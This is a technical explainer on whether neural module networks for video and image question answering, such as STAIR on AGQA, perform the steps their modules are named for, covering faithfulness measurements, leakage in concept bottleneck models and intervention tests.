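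The readout is more useful as a list of its top five names, though half the time none of them is correct, and always guessing the five most common names does nearly as well. Developers could also use readouts to find patterns across many videos, even if individual readouts are unreliable. If Filter often returned "phone" when people held other small objects, developers would know what kind of training example to add.

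#### Times from Localize and Temporal

For frame weights, Wang and colleagues measure overlap, which they call IoU<sub>att</sub>:

overlap = Σ<sub>i</sub> min(a<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> max(a<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

In the four-frame example, the smaller values are 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 1.7. The larger values are 0.2, 1, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.3. The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

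Localize scored 0.23 with supervision. If the correct and predicted spans each lasted ten seconds, an overlap of 0.23 would mean that they shared only 3.7 seconds.

The baseline for Localize is a set of random weights between 0 and 1, which is easy to beat. If an action fills a fraction f of the video, random weights should score about f/(1 + f). The baseline's score of 0.16 therefore suggests that the average action fills about 19% of the video. Giving every frame a weight of 1 would score f, or about 0.19, which is what Localize scored without supervision. By this estimate, the unsupervised module did no better than selecting the whole video every time, and the supervised module did only slightly better.

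Overlap can also be low even when a person could easily find the action from the weights. Suppose Localize gave a weight of 1 to every frame of the action and 0.5 to every other frame. The action would be obvious on a plot of the weights, but if it filled 19% of the video, the overlap would be only 0.32. Some of Localize's low score may therefore come from background weights that are too high rather than peaks in the wrong place. Measuring how often the highest weight falls inside the action would help separate these two causes.

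For Temporal, the baseline chooses two random frames as the start and end of the span. The span always starts at the first frame if the keyword is "before" and always ends at the last frame if the keyword is "after". Temporal scored well above this baseline even without intermediate supervision, and adding that supervision raised its score by only 0.05.

Temporal scored higher than Localize, even though it often works from Localize's output. This may be because the time before or after an action is often longer than the action itself, and long spans are easier to overlap. In the cooking video, a module that selected every frame would score 0.67 on "after cooking" but only 0.33 on the cooking itself. Temporal could also get a fair score by selecting late frames for "after", whatever Localize had found. Ruling this out would require comparing Temporal with a baseline that always selects the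 same part of the video for each keyword.

### Better steps did not always give better answers

The table compares the percentage of correct final answers with and without intermediate supervision. It also includes MAC, a 2018 network that applies attention to the video repeatedly and was the most accurate competing model in these tests.

| Dataset and video features | MAC | STAIR without intermediate supervision | STAIR with intermediate supervision |
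|---|---|---|---|
| AGQA, eight-step features | 49.15 | 50.75 | 51.14 |
| AGQA, I3D features | 52.28 | 53.45 | 55.06 |
| AGQA 2.0, I3D features | 49.67 | 52.06 | 51.41 |

STAIR beat MAC in every comparison, but supervision helped only on the first version of AGQA. With the I3D features, supervision raised accuracy by 1.61 points there and lowered it by 0.65 points on AGQA 2.0. The finer I3D features made more difference than supervision, raising the unsupervised version's accuracy on AGQA by 2.7 points.

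Wang and colleagues suspect that the different losses are hard to coordinate. Training adjusts the same encoder and module parameters to reduce all the losses, and a change that reduces one may increase another. Suppose a question asks what someone held after cooking. If Filter's output contained information about the kitchen as well as the object, the classifier might be more likely to predict "dish", which would reduce the answer loss. But the loss on Filter's names penalizes any resemblance to names outside the correct set, so training has to compromise between a vector that resembles only the correct names and one that helps the classifier predict the answer.

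This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the gain on AGQA, where the losses were the same. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation, for example by reporting results for smaller values of η. The drop on AGQA 2.0 may also be partly chance. The 0.65 points represent roughly 4,300 of the test set's 660,000 or so questions, but those questions concern fewer than 2,000 videos. Retraining STAIR from a different random start could also shift its accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much it varies between runs.

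For someone who wants to audit the steps, the supervised version is still the better choice on AGQA 2.0. Losing 0.65 points of answer accuracy is worthwhile if it doubles the accuracy of Filter's top name.

All these figures come from a generation of small, specialized networks. A later network by Brilli and colleagues answers AGQA 2.0 questions from automatically generated scene graphs. It scored 42.5% on a subset with 100,000 training and 20,000 test questions. They list 49.20% on the full dataset for SHG-VQA, an earlier graph-based system. *Video Understanding* (2026) reports a system that beats another specialized model, MIST-CLIP, by 1.77 points on AGQA 2.0.

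General-purpose models now do much better on similar questions, so answer accuracy is no longer a reason to choose STAIR. On *VideoACE* (2026), a benchmark about actions in video, Google's Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 84.1% of questions about the order of actions and 86.7% of questions about interactions, in a single pass. These scores are not directly comparable with STAIR's because the videos and questions differ from AGQA's.

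### Filter's names as hints for other models

Wang and colleagues also tested whether STAIR's intermediate results could help other models. They added the top name from each Filter step to the question, together with the word that step had received. For example, "What did they take while sitting in the thing they went above?" became "above bag. What did they take while sitting in the thing they went above?" They started with the lowest Filter steps, which are the most accurate, and used up to one, three or five of them, whichever worked best on the validation set.

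This was tried with two models that are old by current standards. GPT-2, a text model from 2019, was adapted by placing the I3D video features before the question. Video-ChatGPT, a video model from 2023, was used without further training.

| Model and dataset | Question alone | With names from STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AGQA | 57.14 | 57.34 |
| GPT-2, AGQA 2.0 | 52.96 | 55.13 |
| Video-ChatGPT, AGQA 2.0 | 35.09 | 40.43 |

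On AGQA 2.0, GPT-2 with the names did better than either GPT-2 or STAIR alone. The names barely helped on the first version of AGQA, perhaps because GPT-2 could already predict many of those answers from the wording. Wang and colleagues tested Video-ChatGPT on a random 1% of the test questions, about 6,600, and repeated the test three times. GPT-3.5, another language model, judged the answers. The gain of 5.34 points was much larger than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was less than one point.

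The gains suggest that the names contain useful information, even though most of them are wrong. Names from the more accurate steps could be especially useful. But Video-ChatGPT had no training on AGQA, so a word such as "bag" might also have helped by showing it what kind of answer the benchmark expects. Wang and colleagues did not report a control using names from a different video. If those names had helped as much, the gain would have had little to do with what Filter found.

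It is also unclear whether the hints ever included STAIR's own answer. Wang and colleagues write that they took a name from every Filter step. For the cooking question, the only Filter step is the root, so the name taken from it would be STAIR's guess at the final answer. Their published example contains a hint for "above" but none for "take", which suggests they left out the root. If they included it, part of the gain could come from combining two models' answers.

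A similar test gave a much smaller gain on AGQA 2.0. *Synthetic Visual Genome 2* (2026) introduces TRASER, a model that generates scene graphs from video, and tests GPT-4.1, itself no longer a current model, on 1,000 open-ended questions from AGQA 2.0. GPT-4.1 scored 25.9% with the video alone, 24.8% with added scene graphs from a weaker model, and 26.3% with added graphs from TRASER. The paper describes the improvement from TRASER's graphs as reliable, but on this dataset it amounts to four questions. The gain was larger on 500 multiple-choice questions from Perception-Test, where TRASER's graphs raised the score from 66.8% to 71.4%. GPT-4.1 also received frames from the video, so it may have needed the graphs less than GPT-2 did.

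None of these tests shows that STAIR's own answer depends on the names. GPT-2 received the word "bag", which could affect its answer directly, but STAIR's later modules receive Filter's vector instead. That vector may also contain information about a chair, a room or a likely answer, and the later modules may use it. Testing this would require changing the vector and checking whether STAIR's answer changes.

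## Do modules do what their names say when only the final answer is trained?

NLVR2 is a collection of sentences, each paired with two images, and the task is to decide whether the sentence describes the images correctly. A module network can turn "All the dogs are black" into a program that counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers are equal:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

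Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, ran a network of this kind on an example with two dogs, only one of them black. The network correctly answered "false", but find[dogs] missed one of the dogs. The find module was also doing filter's job, so it picked out black dogs when the program called for all dogs. If find had returned one black dog and the later modules had worked as named, the counts of dogs and black dogs would both have been one, and the answer would have been "true". Some later step probably made up for the error.

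A low score for a step, like those of STAIR without intermediate supervision, could mean that a module performs its named function poorly or that it has learned a different one. Subramanian and colleagues introduced module-wise faithfulness to test whether modules perform the functions they are named for. They write that earlier work had mostly inspected a few examples by eye. One exception is *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a numerical check of whether attention maps highlight the correct regions in CLEVR's rendered images. The paper's first network answered 98.7% of the questions correctly even though its maps had background noise.

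### Comparing module outputs with human annotations

For the images, Subramanian and colleagues built their modules on LXMERT, a pre-trained model for images and text. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its result. Experts drew the correct boxes in 536 examples for the find, filter, with-relation and relocate modules. With-relation keeps objects that stand in a given relation to others, and relocate moves from one object to a connected one, such as from a dog to its tongue.

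A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a box the experts drew if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match, recall is the share of drawn boxes that have a match, and F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the experts drew two dogs and the `find` module selected three boxes, two on the first dog and one on a rug. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. The overall score is the average F1 over all examples. The best possible score was 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

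The text examples came from DROP, a set of questions about written passages, many of them reports of football games. Here a module such as find spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the spans that each module should select in 215 examples, and the score for a module is

I = −Σ<sub>i</sub> ln(weight on span i),

where lower is better. Say that a report mentions three field goals and the question asks for the longest. The program first calls find[field goal], which should return all three. If find puts a third of its weight on each, it scores 3.3. If it merges two steps and puts 98% on the longest and 1% on each of the others, it scores 9.2. A perfect output scores 0 only when there is a single span, so the measure is better for comparing networks on the same questions than for grading one network.

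Both measurements used gold programs, which are prepared in advance as the correct ones, so that a mistake by the program generator wouldn't count against a module. On the images, the networks also trained with gold programs, which included the words each module should receive. A few of these programs were needlessly complicated, but otherwise the modules had about the best conditions that training on final answers allows.

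### Images: accurate answers from unfaithful modules

| Network | Answer accuracy (%) | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flexible counting | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| counting by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| graph-based counting | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| graph-based, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
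| graph-based, pre-trained on boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| graph-based, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| best possible with the detector's boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

LXMERT scored 71.7% without any modules, so the network with flexible counting lost almost no accuracy by being modular. But its modules rarely selected the right boxes.

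The flexible version of count multiplies the visual features of each box by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through two small neural layers. The features describe what the boxes contain, so those layers can learn to recognize dogs and colors themselves. Training then does little to make the find and filter modules recognize them. In one case find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet count returned the correct number, three.

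The simplest remedy is to take the visual features away from the count module. One version adds up the probabilities. If the total is too high, training can correct it only by changing the modules below, so those modules learn. But this version counts an object twice when two boxes overlap on it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. Graph-based counting fixes much of this with fewer than 300 learned parameters. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph, groups those that overlap and learns to ignore those with low probabilities, still without access to their contents. It was as faithful as plain addition and 1.2 points more accurate.

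The second remedy is to train find and filter on labeled boxes beforehand. Subramanian and colleagues took the boxes from a different dataset, GQA, and used only questions that need no other modules, such as "Are there any red cars?" A proposed box counted as a positive example if its overlap with an annotated object was above 0.75, and as a negative one if it was below 0.25. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, and it required no labels for NLVR2's own images.

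The third remedy is to hide from a module all words except its own, such as "car" in find[car]. LXMERT encodes each word in its context, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may also contain information about "red". find[car] can then return only the red cars, which leaves nothing for filter[red] to remove. To avoid this, Subramanian and colleagues set the vectors of all other words to zero before the module ran. In one example, find[llamas] had selected none of the llamas, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and no llama in the images was eating. It selected them once the other words were hidden. STAIR's modules could merge steps in the same way, since its text encoder also reads the whole question.

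Hiding the words lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when used alone. Combined with pre-training, it produced the most faithful network, and the two together raised faithfulness by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains. This network was 2.5 points less accurate than the one with flexible counting but about four times as faithful. The lower accuracy is worth accepting for anyone who wants to inspect the steps, although the faithfulness score of 0.47 is only about half of the maximum.

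The gains were also uneven, and relocate got slightly worse, falling from 0.27 to 0.21. Its correct boxes covered only 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find, and small objects are harder to annotate and to match. The frequency of an object also mattered, with find scoring 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

The size of the improvement depends on the averaging method. Pooling the boxes from all examples gives faithfulness scores of 0.11 for flexible counting and 0.38 for the best combination. Averaging over each use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55. The best combination scores higher either way, but "four times as faithful" applies only to the main averaging method.

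### Text: labels for some modules help others

The answer score in this table is also an F1, which here measures how closely the predicted answer matches the correct one.

| Network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| no programs in training, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| no programs in training, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
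| programs and supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| programs, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Supervising module outputs improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answers got slightly better. The labels came from rules of thumb for extracting numbers and dates from a passage, and they applied only to the two modules that find them. But the `find` module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, as did `filter`, from 16.9 to 10.7, so modules that train together can evidently benefit from each other's labels. The network trained with programs but no output labels had the worst faithfulness score of the five networks.

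extract-answer is a module that predicts the answer directly from the encoded passage. It is useful for questions that the other modules can't handle, but whenever a program uses it, the other modules get no training, and the shared encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing this shortcut improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 and lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

Removing other modules can have the opposite effect. A program for the longest touchdown should find all the touchdowns and pass them to find-max-num, which picks the longest. Without find-max-num, only find[touchdown] remains, so it has to pick the longest itself. Subramanian and colleagues say that faithfulness worsened to 8.4 when they removed the sorting and comparison modules. That is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2, so the result supports their point only if the network also had supervised outputs, which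 they don't state.

### Why a right answer leaves the steps open

Theoretical work has since described a related problem in systems that apply fixed rules to learned concepts. Such a system can follow the rules and predict the right labels while using the wrong concepts, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes every red light for a pedestrian, and every pedestrian for a red light, will still stop at the right times. More data won't fix this, even if it includes every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and faulty networks always give the same answers. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that the confusion starts to matter in a new situation where red lights and pedestrians call for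 different actions. Module networks have even more room for such errors because they learn many of the operations as well as the concepts.

How far a module's behavior can differ from its name depends on how detailed the final answer is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, reached a much more favorable result a year before Subramanian and colleagues. Given a phrase such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", their network has to mark the pixels of those objects in a rendered image. Its last module, Segment, converts internal features into this mask. After training the network on final masks only, they attached Segment to every earlier step and compared the resulting masks with the correct ones. The overlap remained high at nearly every step, which they called the "first direct and quantitative proof" that modules behave as intended.

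The exception was a module called Unique, which should pass on a single object unchanged. Overlap fell by an average of 0.66 after Unique and recovered after the next module. Unique's output often looked more like everything except the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had come to prepare for the next step, so even here one module did something its name doesn't describe.

*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), which reviews both studies, describes a trade-off. Restricting what modules can compute, or supervising their outputs, makes them more faithful, but restricted modules limit what the network can later learn, and supervision requires annotations. Yet most of Liu and colleagues' modules did their named jobs even though they shared the same general-purpose design. I think the masks and the simple shapes in the images explain much of the difference.

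A mask gives a correct value for every pixel, and the mask for a short phrase such as "the cyan cubes" directly trains steps that occur in the middle of longer phrases. NLVR2's "true" or "false" answers don't provide this guidance. AGQA's answers are mostly a single word or a yes or no, so they are closer to NLVR2's answers than to masks.

### Making steps consistent without labeling them

A later study of DROP, by some of the same researchers, improved faithfulness without any labels for module outputs. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, noticed that questions about the longest field goal, the shortest field goal and the number of field goals all begin with find[field goal]. On the same passage, this step should return the same thing each time. In practice, find returned only the longest one for the first question and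 only the shortest for the second. Gupta and colleagues added a loss that penalizes such differences:

L = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a),

where a and b are the weights that find returns for two paired questions, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They also wrote extra questions, such as "What were the field goals?", to link the existing ones. These needed no answers, because the loss only compares the two outputs.

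With this loss, the overall faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0 on the annotations that Subramanian and colleagues released, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. The scores are on a different scale from those in the 2020 study, so they can only be compared within each study. A smaller experiment tested which pairings mattered.

| Question types that were paired | F1 on longest/shortest | F1 on counting | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
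|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| all three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only "longest" questions with counting questions let the find module return just the longest field goal for both and still be consistent. Adding "shortest" questions prevented this, because no single field goal suits all three question types. Merging steps had hurt counting most, because a count needs the whole list of field goals.

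### Do faithful modules cope better with new questions?

Subramanian and colleagues found that, on images, more faithful networks did no better than less faithful ones on new kinds of programs, even though a `find` module that really finds things should work in programs the network has never run. The least faithful network tended to do best. In three separate tests, they trained on short programs and tested on longer ones, trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on those with two or more, and kept `filter` and `with-relation` apart in training but combined them in the test.

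The result was very different on text, where the training questions asked for maximums or "greater than" comparisons and the test questions asked for minimums or "less than" comparisons. With correct programs supplied, answer F1 was 32.3 without supervised module outputs and 78.3 with them. Merging would explain the gap, because if find has learned to return only the longest touchdown, replacing find-max-num with find-min-num can't recover the shortest.

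None of the image tests reversed an operation in this way, which may be why faithfulness didn't help there. Another possible reason is that 0.47 was too low for any benefit to appear. Subramanian and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Gupta and colleagues' results agree with the text result. On questions that required new combinations of arithmetic steps, consistent training raised F1 from 29.5 to 47.2, and to 54.7 with correct programs, though they caution that the test sets were small. Outside question answering, *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) found that modular systems trained end to end specialize poorly and miss the benefits of perfect specialization, especially on tasks with many rules. Faithful modules can therefore help with new questions, but the image tests show that they don't do so reliably.

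### Is agreement with annotations a good test of faithfulness?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because these reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Subramanian and colleagues present their measure as an example of the graded approach that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, but it breaks this rule by using human-provided correct answers.

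The objection is a strong one, because find[safety pin], which scored 0.05, may well have been searching for safety pins and failing to recognize them. Its output would then be an accurate record of the mistake, which is what a person needs to explain a wrong answer. Pre-training on labeled boxes raises a similar doubt, since it could improve the score by making find better at recognizing objects, without separating any merged steps. Replacing flexible counting with plain addition provides clearer evidence, because it raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 without giving find and filter any new information about what objects look like.

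Still, it is hard to avoid annotations entirely. The name find[dogs] implies that the module locates dogs, and checking this requires an independent record of where the dogs are. Using such a record differs from asking people whether an explanation seems convincing, the practice that mainly worries Jacovi and Goldberg.

A better test would combine annotations with comparisons between sentences. For an image with a black dog and a brown one, the test could run find[dogs] once for "All the dogs are black" and once for "There are two dogs". A module that is poor at recognizing brown dogs should miss the brown one both times, while a module that has merged with filter should miss it only when the sentence mentions black. Together, the two checks could distinguish a weak module from one performing the wrong operation, but consistency between sentences would not be enough on its own, as the loophole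 in Gupta and colleagues' experiment shows.

Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, calls it an open validation problem because tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The missing measurement for video

As of December 2026, no study appears to have repeated or disputed Subramanian and colleagues' full measurement on a module network for video. Wang and colleagues come closest with their step accuracies for STAIR, but those cover only three kinds of module and don't distinguish poor recognition from merged steps.

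The cost of annotation is one likely reason. *ViperGPT* (2023) describes a system that writes Python programs to call pre-trained vision models, and says that evaluating each module's intermediate output is "impractical due to the lack of ground truth labels". AGQA's scene graphs largely remove this obstacle.

With them, one could also look for merged steps. In the cooking question, for example, Localize could use the word "after" in the encoded text to mark the later part of the video, leaving little for Temporal to do. To check, one could change "after" to "before" and run Localize again on the same video. The cooking happens at the same time whichever word is used, so Localize should mark the same frames.

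## Does the final answer depend on the intermediate result that is shown?

Filter may find the television and return the right name, yet contribute little to the answer. Later modules receive the vector itself, and many different vectors produce the same readout, so their outputs can depend on differences that the readout doesn't show.

Suppose a module outputs three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) standing for "television" and (0, 1, 0) for "window". The outputs (0.9, 0.2, 0) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) both read as "television", with "window" second, because the third number lowers both similarities in the same proportion. That number could encode that the person is still in the kitchen, and a later module could use it to predict the answer. Leakage is information that reaches the answer through a step without appearing in that step's readout.

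Intermediate supervision doesn't prevent this. STAIR's loss for Filter depends on the dot products between Filter's output and the name vectors. The third number changes none of these dot products, so the two outputs have the same loss. Whenever H is larger than the number of names, the output can change in at least one direction without changing any of them.

STAIR's encoders can also let information bypass the intermediate result shown, because they mix information across frames and words before any module runs. Even if Temporal gives the television frames a weight of zero, the encoded dishwashing frames may still contain information about the television. In "Did they watch a television after cooking some food?", the vector for "watch" may contain information from the word "television", so Filter could return "television" without finding one in the video.

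The Choose module compares a vector with two options and outputs the more similar one. If the vector comes from Filter, it can affect the answer only by determining which option Choose outputs. But Choose appears only 0.15 times per AGQA program on average, and most other modules that receive Filter's vector use all of it in their computations.

These are inferences from STAIR's published design. Wang and colleagues did not measure leakage, and STAIR may leak very little.

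### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The best evidence on leakage comes from a simpler kind of network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes models that first predict named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and then predict an answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those predictions alone. A concept plays the same role as Filter's name, but these models have one layer of concepts instead of a tree of modules. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the "most fundamental drawback" of learning from concept labels.

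Developers can train the two parts in three ways. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

L = L<sub>answer</sub> + λ L<sub>concepts</sub>,

which has the same form as STAIR's loss, with λ in place of η. Sequential training finishes the concept part first and then trains the answer part on its predictions. Independent training gives the answer part the true concepts instead.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models that had only one of ten concepts available. They compared each with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The table gives the error in the predicted severity grade, so lower is better.

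| Model | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| predictor with true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, predictions from one concept were almost as accurate as predictions from ten. The true value of a single concept isn't enough to predict that accurately, so the number meant to represent it must have contained other information about the X-ray. Independent training avoided most of this and reduced accuracy only slightly when all ten concepts were available.

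Leakage can occur even if the concept part never trains on the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the model's accuracy should have been no better than 50%. With sequential training, it reached 69%.

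The extra accuracy came from the concept probabilities. A network's confidence that a picture shows a 4 depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary the network has learned between fours and other digits. This distance differs from digit to digit, so even a low probability of "4" helps identify which digit the picture shows. The answer part learned to use these small differences in probability.

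Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, on concept whitening, is closer to Filter. This training method removes correlations between concept representations. Researchers usually check its results with a single summary number for each concept, and by that check the concepts looked pure. But the later part of the network received the whole high-dimensional representation, from which the team could still predict the other concepts. Filter's readout also summarizes a larger vector, so a clean readout doesn't show that the rest of the vector is clean.

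Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. In STAIR, Filter's vector for "television" might also encode a prediction that the answer is "yes", or information about the dishes. Parisini and colleagues found both kinds in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector. They argue that the extra information about the answer is the main reason such models are accurate.

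### Why a low leakage score is not enough

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

For the odd-or-even task, Λ is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The measure would be useless for STAIR on AGQA, because the true results of the steps already determine the answer. The best possible accuracy is therefore close to 100%, and Λ would be zero however much STAIR leaked.

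Other scores compare how much information the predicted and true concepts contain about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such scores for four designs. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts leak nothing into the answer and its score is near zero.

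*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this more directly by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. One could test STAIR similarly by training each module on the correct results from a different video. If answer accuracy barely fell, that would show that the design allows the network to answer without correct intermediate results, though the original trained network might still use them.

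### Can training remove leakage, or make it harmless?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from also encoding other information, which in the worst case could be the whole input. They add a penalty that pulls the component toward a fixed value for each concept value, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". A similar penalty on Filter would pull its outputs for all televisions toward one vector. In the three-number example, it would push the third number toward a constant.

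A stricter remedy is to pass on only the name. One choice among 214 names can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 214, or about 7.7 bits, far less than a long vector. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition if a model uses yes/no concepts and trains its two parts independently. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. For an auditor, this is a smaller problem than hidden information, because every "yes" and "no" is visible. But STAIR would probably lose accuracy if it passed on only names, because Filter's top name is wrong about three-quarters of the time.

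*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the named concepts don't contain enough information to determine the answer. On a task of identifying bird species from photographs, a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabeled values reached 73.3% accuracy. A model restricted to the 22 concepts reached 47.6%, although both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

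The larger model's accuracy also improved as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more of its concepts, but only when its training included an extra term. This term is the loss on the answer after the true values have replaced all the predicted concepts. The same idea could work for STAIR if its training sometimes replaced a module's output with the correct one.

The argument for leakage is weaker on AGQA, where the correct steps are enough to determine the answer. Leakage there would mainly help the network answer correctly despite mistakes in its steps. That may raise accuracy, but it would mislead someone who takes the displayed steps as the reason for the answer.

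### Testing dependence by changing a step

The direct way to test whether the answer depends on a step is to change that step's output and see whether the answer changes as the program requires. For "Did they watch a television after cooking some food?", Exists checks Filter's output for a television. Suppose the person did watch one. A tester could replace Filter's vector with the text encoder's vector for "television", then with its vector for "book". The program requires "yes" after the first replacement and "no" after the second.

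The step whose output is replaced should be below the top of the program. In "After cooking some food what did they watch?", Filter is the top module, so replacing its output would replace the answer itself and test only the classifier.

True replacements show whether correcting a step repairs a wrong answer, and false ones show whether a right answer depended on the step. As a control, the tester substitutes a Filter output from another video that also reads as "television". Because the name stays the same, the answer should not change. The invented numbers below show what three different networks might do in 100 trials of each kind of replacement.

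| What the answer depends on | True name repairs a wrong answer | False name changes a right answer as required | Same name leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| nothing in this step | 6 | 4 | 99 |
| other content of the vector | 48 | 55 | 58 |

In the last row, the control changes 42 answers even though the name stays the same, so the network is reacting to something in the vector other than the name. False names change more than half of the answers in that row, but this doesn't show that the answers depend partly on the name.

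The count should include only replacements for which the program requires a different answer. Replacing "book" with "phone", for example, should not change the answer to a question about a television. AGQA's scene graphs make this easy to check, since a computer can rerun the program with the altered result. Questions with many possible answers give stronger evidence than yes/no questions, where any change in the answer produces the required one.

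For Localize, a tester could set the weights to 1 in the correct span and 0 elsewhere, then move the span and check whether the answer changes. Deleting frames from the original video shows whether the answer depends on those frames, but they could affect the answer without passing through Localize.

A network can also fail because a replacement is unlike its usual inputs. The text encoder's vector for "television" may differ from anything that Filter normally produces, so Exists might fail on that vector even if it relies on Filter's output in ordinary use. Using a vector from another video reduces this problem, but that vector may still conflict with the program's other inputs.

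Corrections can even make predictions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, using models trained with the extra loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. The average loss was lower after all 50 corrections than at the start, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point. They suggest that the answer part had learned to work with particular combinations of predicted concepts and leaked information, and that a partial correction produced combinations it had not seen in training.

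Adding a penalty for any single correction that increased the loss reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The increases in loss were small, but they matter for auditing because people usually correct only a few steps. If a correction makes an answer worse, the answer depends on that part of the network, but not in the way the program specifies.

Researchers routinely test concept bottleneck models by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report no such test for STAIR. A related experiment on video replaced all the intermediate labels at once, in a system whose answers have to depend on them.

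### A system that answers only from labels

In *Neural-Symbolic VideoQA*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built NS-VideoQA, which converts a video into a list of labels and then uses a symbolic executor to answer questions from that list. They tested it on AGQA-Decomp, which splits AGQA's questions into simpler sub-questions.

Two networks make up its scene parser. One detects objects in each frame and predicts how the person relates to them, producing labels such as (person, holding, blanket). The other finds actions and predicts when each one starts and ends. For the thirty-second cooking video, its output might look like this:

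`(person, cooking, food, 0, 10)`
`(person, watching, television, 10, 20)`
`(person, washing, dish, 20, 30)`

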